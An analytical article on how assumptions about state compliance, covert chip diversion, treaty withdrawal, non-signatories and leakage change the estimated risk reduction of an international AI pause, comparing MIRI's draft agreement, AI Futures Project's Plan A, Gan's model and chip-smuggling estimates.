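# Compliance, evasion and leakage assumptions in models of an international AI pause

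## What does a pause estimate assume about who obeys?

An international AI pause is an agreement among states to halt or cap the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day) for a fixed or open-ended term. People who argue for a pause mostly fear that companies will build systems they cannot control before anyone knows how to make those systems safe. Some of them estimate a pause's risk reduction, which is the probability of an AI catastrophe without the pause minus the probability with it, in percentage points.

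Estimates of the risk with a pause need to specify who complies in more detail than they usually do. Someone who claims that a pause halves the risk must be assuming some pattern of compliance. The most natural assumption is the best case, in which every state that matters signs, every signatory complies until the pause ends, and nobody outside the agreement speeds up. Changing that assumption changes the estimated effect of the pause, even if the estimate of how dangerous AI is stays the same.

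### What a pause would stop, and why proposals count chips

How much AI development a pause would stop depends on the terms of the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times that much, so the limit is below what existing systems have used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft agreement also restricts research that would make AI more capable in other ways. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley concerned with extinction risk from AI, and they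 want the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially decades. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that developers could keep serving existing models to customers under the same draft.

Plan A, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more permissive. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets out the plan's timeline before testing it with an economic model. Under the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Capabilities keep rising until 2035, under a ceiling that both sides lift together. "Pause" can therefore mean a freeze below today's frontier or a five-year stop well above it, and a risk figure for one is of little use in estimating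 the other.

Both proposals rely on counting computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard reasons. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. A government can deny someone a physical chip far more easily than an algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and few firms can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of manufacturing for the most advanced AI chips at about 90%.

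Since chips differ in power, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices) together outside a monitored facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to January 8, 2026. That is enough for over 900,000 clusters of the largest size the draft would allow without monitoring. New capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI (2026).

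Compute is an imperfect measure, though, because better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical reduction of about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. A party could therefore obey every rule about chips and still end the term with more dangerous systems than it had at the start. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that a cap on training compute will not pause AI development, even if it is set below common practice, and the MIRI draft adds limits on research.

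### Four ways for a pause to fail

A covert project is a secret AI programme that breaches the agreement, usually run by a signatory state or inside one. Inspections exist mainly to catch these projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes an adversary state willing to spend billions of dollars on the forbidden work and possibly billions more on evading verification. Planners who take the threat seriously allow for some evasion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the plan assumes 1.5% of existing chips stay hidden.

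A party can also withdraw openly, by announcing that it is leaving or by training in plain view, which leaves nothing to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the project. Finke finds precedents in arms control. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both let a state withdraw if it cites extraordinary events, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's exit from the NPT as legitimate. For AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data centre on record took to build. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must help neutralise its chip clusters.

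States that never signed can also undermine a pause without breaking any promise, even if every signatory complies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would last only until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly do not expect a purely domestic halt to be stable for long, though they think it might buy time to negotiate.

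Leakage is risky development that increases outside the agreement because of the restraint inside it. If a non-signatory trains a large model in 2031, that counts as leakage if it did so because customers or researchers put out of work by the pause moved there, but as carrying on if it would have trained the model anyway. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post on states that refuse to join, describes several routes. Researchers relocate, and even a handful matter because few people can advance the frontier. Firms free of compliance costs undercut those that bear them. Signatories may also quietly move research to places without monitors. The leakage rate is the increase outside divided by the reduction inside, so if a pause removes 100 units of risky work and 15 reappear abroad, the rate is 15%.

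These failures can also trigger one another. In Finke's representative example, a state invokes the treaty's withdrawal clause because a non-signatory has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. An analyst who assigns each failure an independent probability will miss this dependence.

### From "if they keep it" to "on average"

A conditional estimate gives the risk supposing that the parties comply. Gan labels one this way, using the words "if compliance holds" to introduce modelled results in which a 12-month mutual pause brings the risk down to 27%, from 80% in a race. A government can use such a figure to judge what full compliance would be worth. But a government deciding whether to sign has to consider every possible outcome, including the deal's collapse, so it needs an expected value, which weights the risk in each outcome by that outcome's probability.

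The simplest version has two branches. Let c be the probability of compliance, meaning that every party keeps the terms for the whole term. Then

expected risk = c × (risk if kept) + (1 − c) × (risk if broken)

Take an invented example, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The risk of catastrophe is 40% with no pause, 15% if the parties keep the pause, and 45% if one of them breaks it. Advocates would naturally advertise a reduction of 25 points. Now suppose the probability of compliance is 0.8, which would be a fairly optimistic view of a treaty between rivals. Expected risk is

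0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45% = 12% + 9% = 21%

and the expected reduction is 40 − 21 = 19 points. In relative terms, a pause that cuts risk by more than 60% on paper cuts it by a little under half on average. Each further ten-point drop in the probability of compliance costs another three points, because the two branches lie thirty points apart. At even odds only 10 of the 25 points are left.

The four failures enter this formula in different places. A covert project or an open withdrawal is a breach, so the chance of either lowers c. Non-signatories and leakage don't affect c, because neither breaches the agreement, but they raise the risk if kept. An estimate can therefore include a realistic probability of cheating and still be too optimistic, if its 15% for the risk if kept leaves out continued AI development in the rest of the world.

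### When a broken pause is worse than none

In the example the broken pause carries more risk than no pause at all, 45% against 40%. So there must be some probability of compliance below which the world would do better not to try. To find it, set expected risk equal to the no-pause risk and solve for c:

c × 15 + (1 − c) × 45 = 40

c = (45 − 40) / (45 − 15) = 5/30 = 1/6

Compared with no pause, an agreement that is kept lowers the risk of catastrophe by 25 points, while one that is broken raises it by 5. A pause therefore reduces expected risk if the probability of compliance is above one in six. That threshold is low, but passing it doesn't settle whether a pause is worth trying, because the benefit just above it is small. At a compliance probability of 0.2, the expected reduction is one point. The calculation also counts only catastrophe, so it leaves out other effects, such as the delay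 to AI's benefits.

The bar is low only because the example sets the penalty for a breach at 5 points. The usual argument for having a penalty at all concerns which countries keep developing AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which favours a pause, warns that when only some countries join, the careful ones hold back and "the reckless race ahead". A breach has the same effect, because the state that cheats is probably not the one that worried most about the danger, and it then reaches the most dangerous systems first or level with a more careful rival. Gan's model shows a related effect without cheating. When the leading country adopts certain safety rules on its own and its follower keeps racing, the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe falls but the global probability rises, because the follower catches up late in the process, when capabilities are high.

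In Gan's model, a pause stops capability research, but computing power keeps growing. Whoever breaks the pause, or resumes racing after it fails, therefore has more hardware than at the start and moves faster. The MIRI team expects other states that learned of a dash for superintelligence to try to sabotage it, or to stop complying and join the race if they were not sure sabotage would work.

Others see no such penalty. Astral Codex Ten says that if the agreement falls apart, "we're right back where we started". On that assumption, the risk if the pause is broken equals the risk without a pause, the break-even probability is zero, and the expected reduction is the advertised reduction multiplied by c (20 points in the example, when c is 0.8). In Gan's treaty game, a breach can even leave the risk lower than it would be without an agreement. The game sets the probability of catastrophe at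 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one secretly advances, and 40% if both race. A one-sided breach is therefore half as dangerous as having no agreement, and if the other country finds out in time and restarts, the risk only returns to 40%. With those numbers, the pause is not a mistake however low the probability of compliance.

None of this is strong evidence. The MIRI post argues from incentives and gives no number for the penalty, and Gan says that the game's risks are chosen inputs. The outcome probably depends heavily on when the breach comes. Safety research continues during the pause in Gan's model, and in its illustrative calibration one year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A pause that collapses in its fourth year might therefore leave the world safer than no pause, despite the extra chips, while one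 that collapses in its fourth month has allowed very little research and may have erased the more careful side's lead.

The value of c also depends on the length of the pause, because c covers the whole term. Suppose an agreement has a 95% chance of surviving each year, which is another invented number. It then has a 77% chance of lasting five years, 60% of lasting ten and 36% of lasting twenty. With the example's risks, the five-year pause gives an expected risk of about 22%. The twenty-year pause gives about 29%, even if two decades of research reduce the risk if kept to zero. This comparison holds the risk of a broken pause at 45% however late the break comes. That is surely too harsh on the longer agreement, but an advocate of it would have to estimate by how much.

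## What do published estimates assume about compliance?

Gan provides the most detailed published figures for what an AI pause would achieve, using an economic model that calculates the probability of catastrophe month by month. In the runs behind the headline results, both countries stop improving their AI for the length of the pause, and neither cheats or leaves early. The results are therefore estimates of the risk if both countries comply.

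The model takes its starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, which offered them as examples in a proposal about American regulation. The reliability of the results therefore depends on that group's judgements as well as on the model's equations.

### How the model works

Gan models AI development from the Automated Coder, a system that can automate machine learning engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientists in every domain. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 between these two points, and Gan calls the time this takes the takeoff period.

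A developer's computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does with it. (The nine-month doubling that Epoch AI reports is for the whole world's chips.) The developer divides K among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Capability then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. The square root means that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. The term φ(F) stands for the help that AI gives to AI research, and it grows tenfold between the two milestones. With more chips and better assistants arriving together, progress is slow at first and then very fast. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and capability covers the second half of the distance in the last three.

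Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at 0.086 units a month when it gets its usual 5% of compute. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. The model generously assumes that early findings keep their full value for every later system, though a technique that works on one generation of AI may fail on the next.

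The danger at any moment is a hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having systems of a given capability in use, which builds up each month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, which builds up with each step in capability. Each unit of safety knowledge cuts both dangers to 37% of what they were.

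Gan turns the hazard into a probability by adding it up over the whole period to get a total, H, and computing 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. For a leading country that develops AI at full speed, H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Most of that danger comes at the end of takeoff. With the calibrated values, the hazard rises roughly 250-fold, from about 0.005 a month when takeoff begins to about 1.2 a month when it finishes. A pause at the start of takeoff therefore adds little danger. Nobody is training stronger systems during the pause, so the only remaining danger comes from systems in use. That danger is about 0.24% a month and falls as knowledge accumulates.

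The pause also frees half of the developer's compute. In the runs reported below, that half goes to safety research, raising its share from 5% to 55%, which makes learning about 2.2 times as fast under the model's formula. A year at this higher share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 11% of what it would have been, compared with 36% for a year at the usual 5% share.

A second country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, and it becomes dangerous once it reaches the Automated Coder. It learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research and stop adopting improvements, so the gap between them stays the same.

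### The judgements behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 AI Futures Project post on how the United States might slow its own AI companies. The post expresses high uncertainty and gives the figures "for the sake of example". In the example, independent assessors estimate a 75% chance that a full-speed takeoff would lead to irreversible AI takeover.

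The post then puts the risk at around 40% under a "safety-case regime". Each company would give third-party assessors the same access as its employees. The assessors would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would cap that risk. In the post's example, which has three frontier companies, the risk averages roughly 1% a month.

This regime is not a pause, and no other country has agreed to it. The example assumes that China does not regulate adequately and that American companies hold back only as much as they can without losing their lead. It also assumes that the regime works. AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe, and that a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this rule than with a plain limit on compute. The 40% figure includes no separate adjustment for either risk.

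Gan derives the effectiveness of safety research from that 40%. The assumption is that if a developer stopped for 12 months at the Automated Coder level, continued its usual safety research and gained no compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 40%, which lowers H from 1.39 to 0.51. The pause itself adds about 0.02 to H, so the knowledge gained during the year has to reduce the 1.39 that would otherwise follow the pause to about 0.49, or 36% of its size. To do this, knowledge has to accumulate at 0.086 units a month.

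The 36% is how effective a year of safety research would have to be for a judgement about American regulation to hold for a 12-month stop, so it is not evidence that the research would be that effective. Gan says that moving the figure from one setting to the other is a modelling assumption.

The 75% matters at least as much, because a pause cannot remove more risk than there was. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and also reports a lower case, in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk and a race between the two countries carries 28%. In that case, even a perfect pause could not reduce the risk by more than 28 points. The headline reductions are irrelevant to someone who puts the risk of unpaused AI at 10%, however reliable the treaty is.

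Several other inputs are Gan's own assumptions, including that systems in use and steps in capability each account for half of the danger, and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any country's catastrophe risk.

### When the danger ends

In the two-country model, Gan considers two rules for what happens when one country completes the transition to top-expert-level AI. Under the first-arrival rule, all danger ends once the first country does so, for example because the winner might use its systems to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. Under the independent rule, each country's programme stays dangerous until that programme completes the transition.

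The main results use the first-arrival rule, which Gan calls a substantive assumption rather than a result of the model. It is a strong assumption because it requires that the winner's AI is safe and that the winner is able and willing to neutralise a rival great power's AI programme almost as soon as it finishes its own.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for a pause because the leader reduces its danger much more than the follower does. After 24 months, the leader has accumulated enough safety knowledge to cut its danger to about 1% of what it would have been. The follower learns more slowly and has cut its own only to about 36%. Under the first-arrival rule, the count stops before most of the follower's danger arrives, so a 24-month pause leaves a 7% risk, compared with 79% under the independent rule.

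### Results for a pause that both countries keep

If both countries race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe under the first-arrival rule is 80%. That is five percentage points higher than for the leader alone, because the follower adds some danger before the leader finishes. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the probability to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%.

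The gains from a longer pause run out because the pause itself carries a small risk. Both countries keep using systems at about the Automated Coder level. Under the hazard equation, the leader's share of that risk is about 1.3% over a long pause, more than half of the 2.3% that remains after 36 months. Gan concludes that choosing a duration requires weighing the downsides of delay as well as the risk.

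The pause in these results includes safety work as well as a halt in training. Both countries continue their safety programmes, and the leader puts its freed compute into safety. When Gan has the leader pause alone for 12 months, the risk is 29% with safety research, but still 71% if the leader gives all of its compute to customers. A treaty that verified the halt in training but left safety research voluntary could therefore have perfect compliance and deliver only a small part of the estimated reduction.

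Gan also tests a stricter agreement, under which the follower has to match the leader's safety research. This cuts the remaining risk by 22% for a 12-month pause, 39% for a 24-month pause and 32% for a 36-month pause (from 2.3% to 1.6%). It also adds a commitment that the parties have to keep and inspectors have to check.

The model also makes favorable assumptions about the end of the pause. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the rest of the takeoff goes much faster once development resumes. By the capability equation, the leader needs about 11 months to complete it after a 12-month pause and 3.6 months after a 36-month pause, compared with 18 months without a pause. But the model calculates the danger from new systems per capability step, not per month, so a faster climb adds danger only by leaving less time for learning. In the model, a faster climb even reduces the danger from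 systems in use, because the developer spends fewer months at each level.

AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about stored-up compute, which it says "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". It is describing a deal that collapses, but a scheduled restart at full speed would release the same chips. If institutions and safety teams cope badly with a takeoff that lasts under four months, the 2.3% estimate is too low even if nobody breaks the pause.

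A slower takeoff also weakens the results. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed takeoff of 36 months and refits the model to the same targets. The risk of a race rises to 87%. A 24-month pause leaves a risk of 26.1%, up from 7%, and a 36-month pause leaves 10.3%. The follower accounts for 8.9 points of that 10.3%, so matched safety research becomes much more valuable, cutting the remaining risk to 1.5%.

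Thirty-six months is a slow but not extreme case. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts for this period whose medians range from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### Where a breach would enter

Gan assumes compliance by setting capability research to zero in both countries during the pause. These runs include no probability of a covert project, which would put research above zero in one country, or of an open withdrawal, which would end the pause before its scheduled date. The model contains only two countries, so there are no non-signatories and leakage is zero by construction.

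This matters more for longer pauses. Under the first-arrival rule, if the leader stops for 12 months and the follower races throughout, the risk is 29%, compared with 27% when both comply. But if the leader stops for longer than 12 months, a racing follower overtakes it, so the risk can fall to 7% or 2.3% only if the follower complies.

A small chance of failure also affects those longer pauses most. If a 36-month pause has a 5% chance of collapsing into a race with an 80% risk, that chance alone contributes 4 percentage points to the expected risk, more than the 2.3% for a pause that holds. The 4 points are probably an overestimate, because both sides would have learned something about safety before a late collapse, making the race less dangerous than one from the start. Still, an analyst who wants a better estimate for a three-year pause would do better to work on the probability of collapse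 than to keep refining the 2.3%.

Gan uses a separate game, in which each country weighs the gains from cheating, to examine whether the parties would comply. With the payoffs chosen for the main example, both countries find cooperation worthwhile only up to month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. The 24-month and 36-month risk figures therefore assume compliance for longer than the game supports in that example. The risks chosen for the game are also milder than the simulated ones, so the two sets of results cannot simply be multiplied together.

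### Figures for Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement of Plan A, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a scenario of this kind, the writers choose how much compliance there is. It can show what a working agreement might look like, but it is not evidence that a real delay would last until 2040.

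In their notes to a podcast episode on Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. They also report that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

The 5–20% is the chance that governments adopt such a plan, and neither number is a probability of compliance. Someone deciding whether to campaign for Plan A needs the chance of adoption, because most campaigns for unlikely treaties fail. A government considering the finished text should instead ask how likely the other side is to comply.

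The 15% is harder to interpret because "under Plan A" could mean that the plan works as written, or that governments adopt it and may later abandon it. In the first case, the expected risk is higher than 15%, just as 15% became 21% in the previous section's invented example. In the second, the 15% already allows for the plan failing, so applying the discount again would count that risk twice.

This 15% can't be subtracted from the AI Futures Project's 75% to estimate how much a pause reduces risk. The 15% refers to total catastrophe, while the 75% refers to irreversible AI takeover and is an example for a full-speed takeoff of 18 months. The AI Futures Project says that an international agreement could add years and potentially decades of delay, compared with a year or so from American restraint alone, but it gives no risk figure for that longer delay.

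Gan's results cannot fill the gap, even though Gan presents the paper as a test that Plan A must pass. Its simulated pauses begin at the Automated Coder, where waiting adds little risk. Plan A pauses in 2035 at the level of top human experts, close to the far end of the model's capability range. On Gan's calibrated values, a developer that raced halfway through that range and then stopped would face a hazard of about 5% a month from the systems already in use, more than twenty times the hazard at the Automated Coder. Plan A's hazard should be lower than that, because its managed slowdown from 2029 would have given more time for safety research, but the published runs do not show how much lower.

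The plan is more specific about evasion and outsiders. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check compliance. About 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The plan's case for verification is that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

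### The estimates side by side

The table lists the published risk with and without each measure. Figures that the writers chose as inputs or examples are labeled as such.

| Estimate | Claimed reduction | Compliance assumption | Covert share | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, 12-month mutual pause | 80% to 27% (53 points) | Assumed | Zero | None in the model |
| Gan, 24-month mutual pause | 80% to 7% (73 points) | Assumed | Zero | None in the model |
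| Gan, 36-month mutual pause | 80% to 2.3% (about 78 points) | Assumed | Zero | None in the model |
| Gan, 36-month mutual pause with a slower takeoff | 87% to 10.3% (about 77 points) | Assumed | Zero | None in the model |
| Gan, agreement game | 40% to 10% (30 points), chosen inputs | Derived from incentives | Not stated | None in the model |
| AI Futures Project, American safety-case regime | 75% to about 40% (35 points), given as an example | Assumed for American companies | Not stated | China does not regulate adequately, and the United States stays ahead |
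| Kokotajlo on Plan A, reported by Rodriguez and Cox | Roughly 15% risk remains | Conditional on Plan A | 1.5% of existing chips, as Astral Codex Ten reports | The deal starts with the United States and China and later adds other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |

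## How much computing power could a signatory hide?

Gan's runs contain no covert project, but *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, so it needs an estimate of how much compute could be hidden. Its covert-project supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) by the time the deal starts, without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation".

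A reader quotes that passage in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, posted the day after the plan's release. The passage describes what China could obtain if it tried, without giving a probability that it would try. The word "unambiguous" sets a high standard, since American intelligence might strongly suspect a diversion of this size and still be unable to prove it. The estimate also assumes "competent US execution" of Plan A's policies.

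The condition about competence matters most. Astral Codex Ten explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that benefits them. This is reasonable for a recommendation, but it means China might hide more than 1.4% from an American government that was distracted, short of inspectors or late to start.

Competent enforcement begins with the supply of chips. Under the plan, both governments send auditors to the few factories that make AI chips and let new chips go only to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Investigators use the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace existing chips outside the giant data centres. If all this works, very few chips can go missing once the deal takes effect, and a covert project has to rely on those its government set aside beforehand. A government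 could presumably set aside more chips with three years' notice of the deal than with one year's.

AI Futures Project's follow-up post calls the modelling a current best guess and says that "many on our team had different intuitions" during the writing. It also lists covert projects among the subjects where outside researchers could significantly improve the analysis. The top of the interval is fourteen times the bottom, which reflects some of this uncertainty, but the interval doesn't account for the chance that enforcement is incompetent.

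### Putting the figures on one scale

Sources give several other numbers for Plan A's hidden chips, some as counts and others as percentages, so comparing them requires knowing the size of the world's stock. AI Futures Project assumes about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. That looks plausible, since Epoch AI's count of 15 million in January 2026 would grow to 240 million by January 2029 if it kept doubling every nine months.

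China's own stock provides a second comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, puts the same quantity of chips at roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies China had about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. The last column of the table assumes China still has 9% in 2029, or 18 million H100e.

| Figure | H100e | Share of world stock | Share of China's stock |
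|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the supplement's interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8% |
| Top of the supplement's interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16% |
| Untraced chips, as Astral Codex Ten reports | 3 million | 1.5% | 17% |

The 500,000 H100e comes from a scenario branch in which China runs a covert project. A reader says the 1.5 million is the supplement's median, and one of the plan's authors replies that it is the amount before accounting for detection. Inspectors would probably catch large diversions more often than small ones, so undetected projects would tend to be smaller. That may be why the branch uses only a third of the median.

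The median of 0.75%, or 1.5 million H100e, is a little odd because it falls exactly midway between 0.1% and 1.4%. When an estimate spans a factor of fourteen, its median is usually closer to the low end. Here that would be around 0.37%, or 750,000 H100e. The 1.5 million may be a simple midpoint, or it may come from a version of the model with different inputs. An analyst who needs a central value should try both 750,000 and 1.5 million.

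Astral Codex Ten says that investigators can track down 98.5% of the world's existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. That 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's interval, and the blog uses it for a scenario in which China has hidden as much as it can. But the same post says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in inspected sites, which is a much stronger claim. The remaining 1.5% of China's chips would be about 270,000 H100e, or 0.14% of the world's total. Inspectors would see about 92% of China's compute if the supplement's median is right, and about 84% at the top of its interval.

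In their notes to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox give 99% as the share of compute in large, declarable data centres. This differs from the share that inspectors could trace, because most owners of the other 1%, about 2 million H100e in smaller sites in 2029, presumably have nothing to hide, and a government could fail to declare a large data centre.

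All the shares in the table are for the start of the deal. If inspectors keep new chips away from a covert project, its share of compute shrinks as the legal stock grows. Plan A lets legal compute grow for this reason. If the legal stock doubled every year, a hidden share of 0.75% would fall below 0.1% in just under three years, although the covert project would still have every chip it started with. An agreement that froze chip production would leave the hidden share unchanged.

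### What counts as hidden

A chip counts as hidden only if the agreement requires a party to show it. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100e on what anyone may keep together outside a monitored facility. A university could therefore keep 12 H100s in a basement without telling inspectors, but a company with 20 in an unmonitored room would be in breach, even if it used them only to forecast the weather.

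The limit is on computing power, so the number of chips it allows depends on the type of chip. At the conversion rate in Epoch AI's data, 16 H100e is about fifty of Nvidia's older A100s but only six or seven of the more recent B200s. It will presumably take even fewer future chips to reach the limit.

A higher limit would make the hidden share look smaller without reducing the number of chips. If the limit were 1,000 H100e, a cluster of 900 would no longer be a violation, but it would be just as useful for training. Plan A is stricter and sends all AI chips to licensed data centres, so its untraced 1.5% could include small clusters that the MIRI draft would allow. To estimate how much compute is available for forbidden work, an analyst should therefore add the chips that the rules leave unmonitored to the chips that someone conceals.

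Training spread over many small sites weakens the assumption that only large facilities matter, although MIRI's researchers still expect monitors to detect it.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

No AI treaty exists to test these figures against. The closest real case is the American ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

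If 660,000 H100e is 3% of the world's stock, as claimed, the world total is about 22 million, higher than the 15 million in Epoch AI's earlier count. With a total of 15 million, the share would be 4.4%. The comparisons below use 22 million, which is more favourable to Plan A.

Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled into China in two ways, by counting the chips that leave the legitimate supply chain and by counting those that reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so an analyst can check whether the two estimates roughly agree.

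Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted chip exports from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that compute. In one, the US Department of Justice accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

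Epoch AI therefore reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated reports, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has a far larger effect. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The true total would be 1.25 times what investigators found if they detected 80% of diversion, and ten times if they detected 10%. Epoch AI says the available evidence does not allow a confident choice between these two rates. The export-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e.

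At the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that bypass the vendors, which it puts at 18% of the total. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the export side. Averaging narrows the interval, as Epoch AI points out, which would be fine if the two sides were independent. But they probably count some of the same chips, and a few cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range is likely wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

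Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. That is about 103,000 H100e of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 159,000 H100e; it counts somewhat more chips and thinks more of them were recent models. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS work to 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e.

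The three estimates are fairly close, given how wide their intervals are, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

Estimates based only on documented shipments are much lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS used a six-month window of government records and counted only chips that the documents named, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

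Legal compute is hard to count from outside too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that this covered only 10–20% of what existed, though the owners had not necessarily concealed the rest. To get from 20% to its 98.5%, Plan A depends heavily on company records and inspections that outside researchers do not have.

### Would joint inspections do better?

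The fairest comparison with Plan A uses a single year of smuggling, because the supplement gives China a one-year start. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or about 2.2% of the world's stock at the end of that year, with a 90% interval of 0.9% to 5.9%. The supplement's range is 0.1% to 1.4%, with a reported median of 0.75%. AI Futures Project is in effect assuming that competent American enforcement would hold a determined Chinese government to about a third of the share that smugglers obtained in 2025.

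That could well be right, because export controls are a weak test of an inspected agreement. The United States enforces them alone, and selling the banned chips is legal inside China. Under a pause, the Chinese government would have promised to declare its chips, and American auditors would have access to its factories and data centres. Many smuggled chips would then be fairly easy to find, because the companies that bought them wanted to run ordinary AI businesses and had little reason to hide them from their own government. The chips are also spread among many buyers, so a covert project would have to bring them under government control without anyone noticing.

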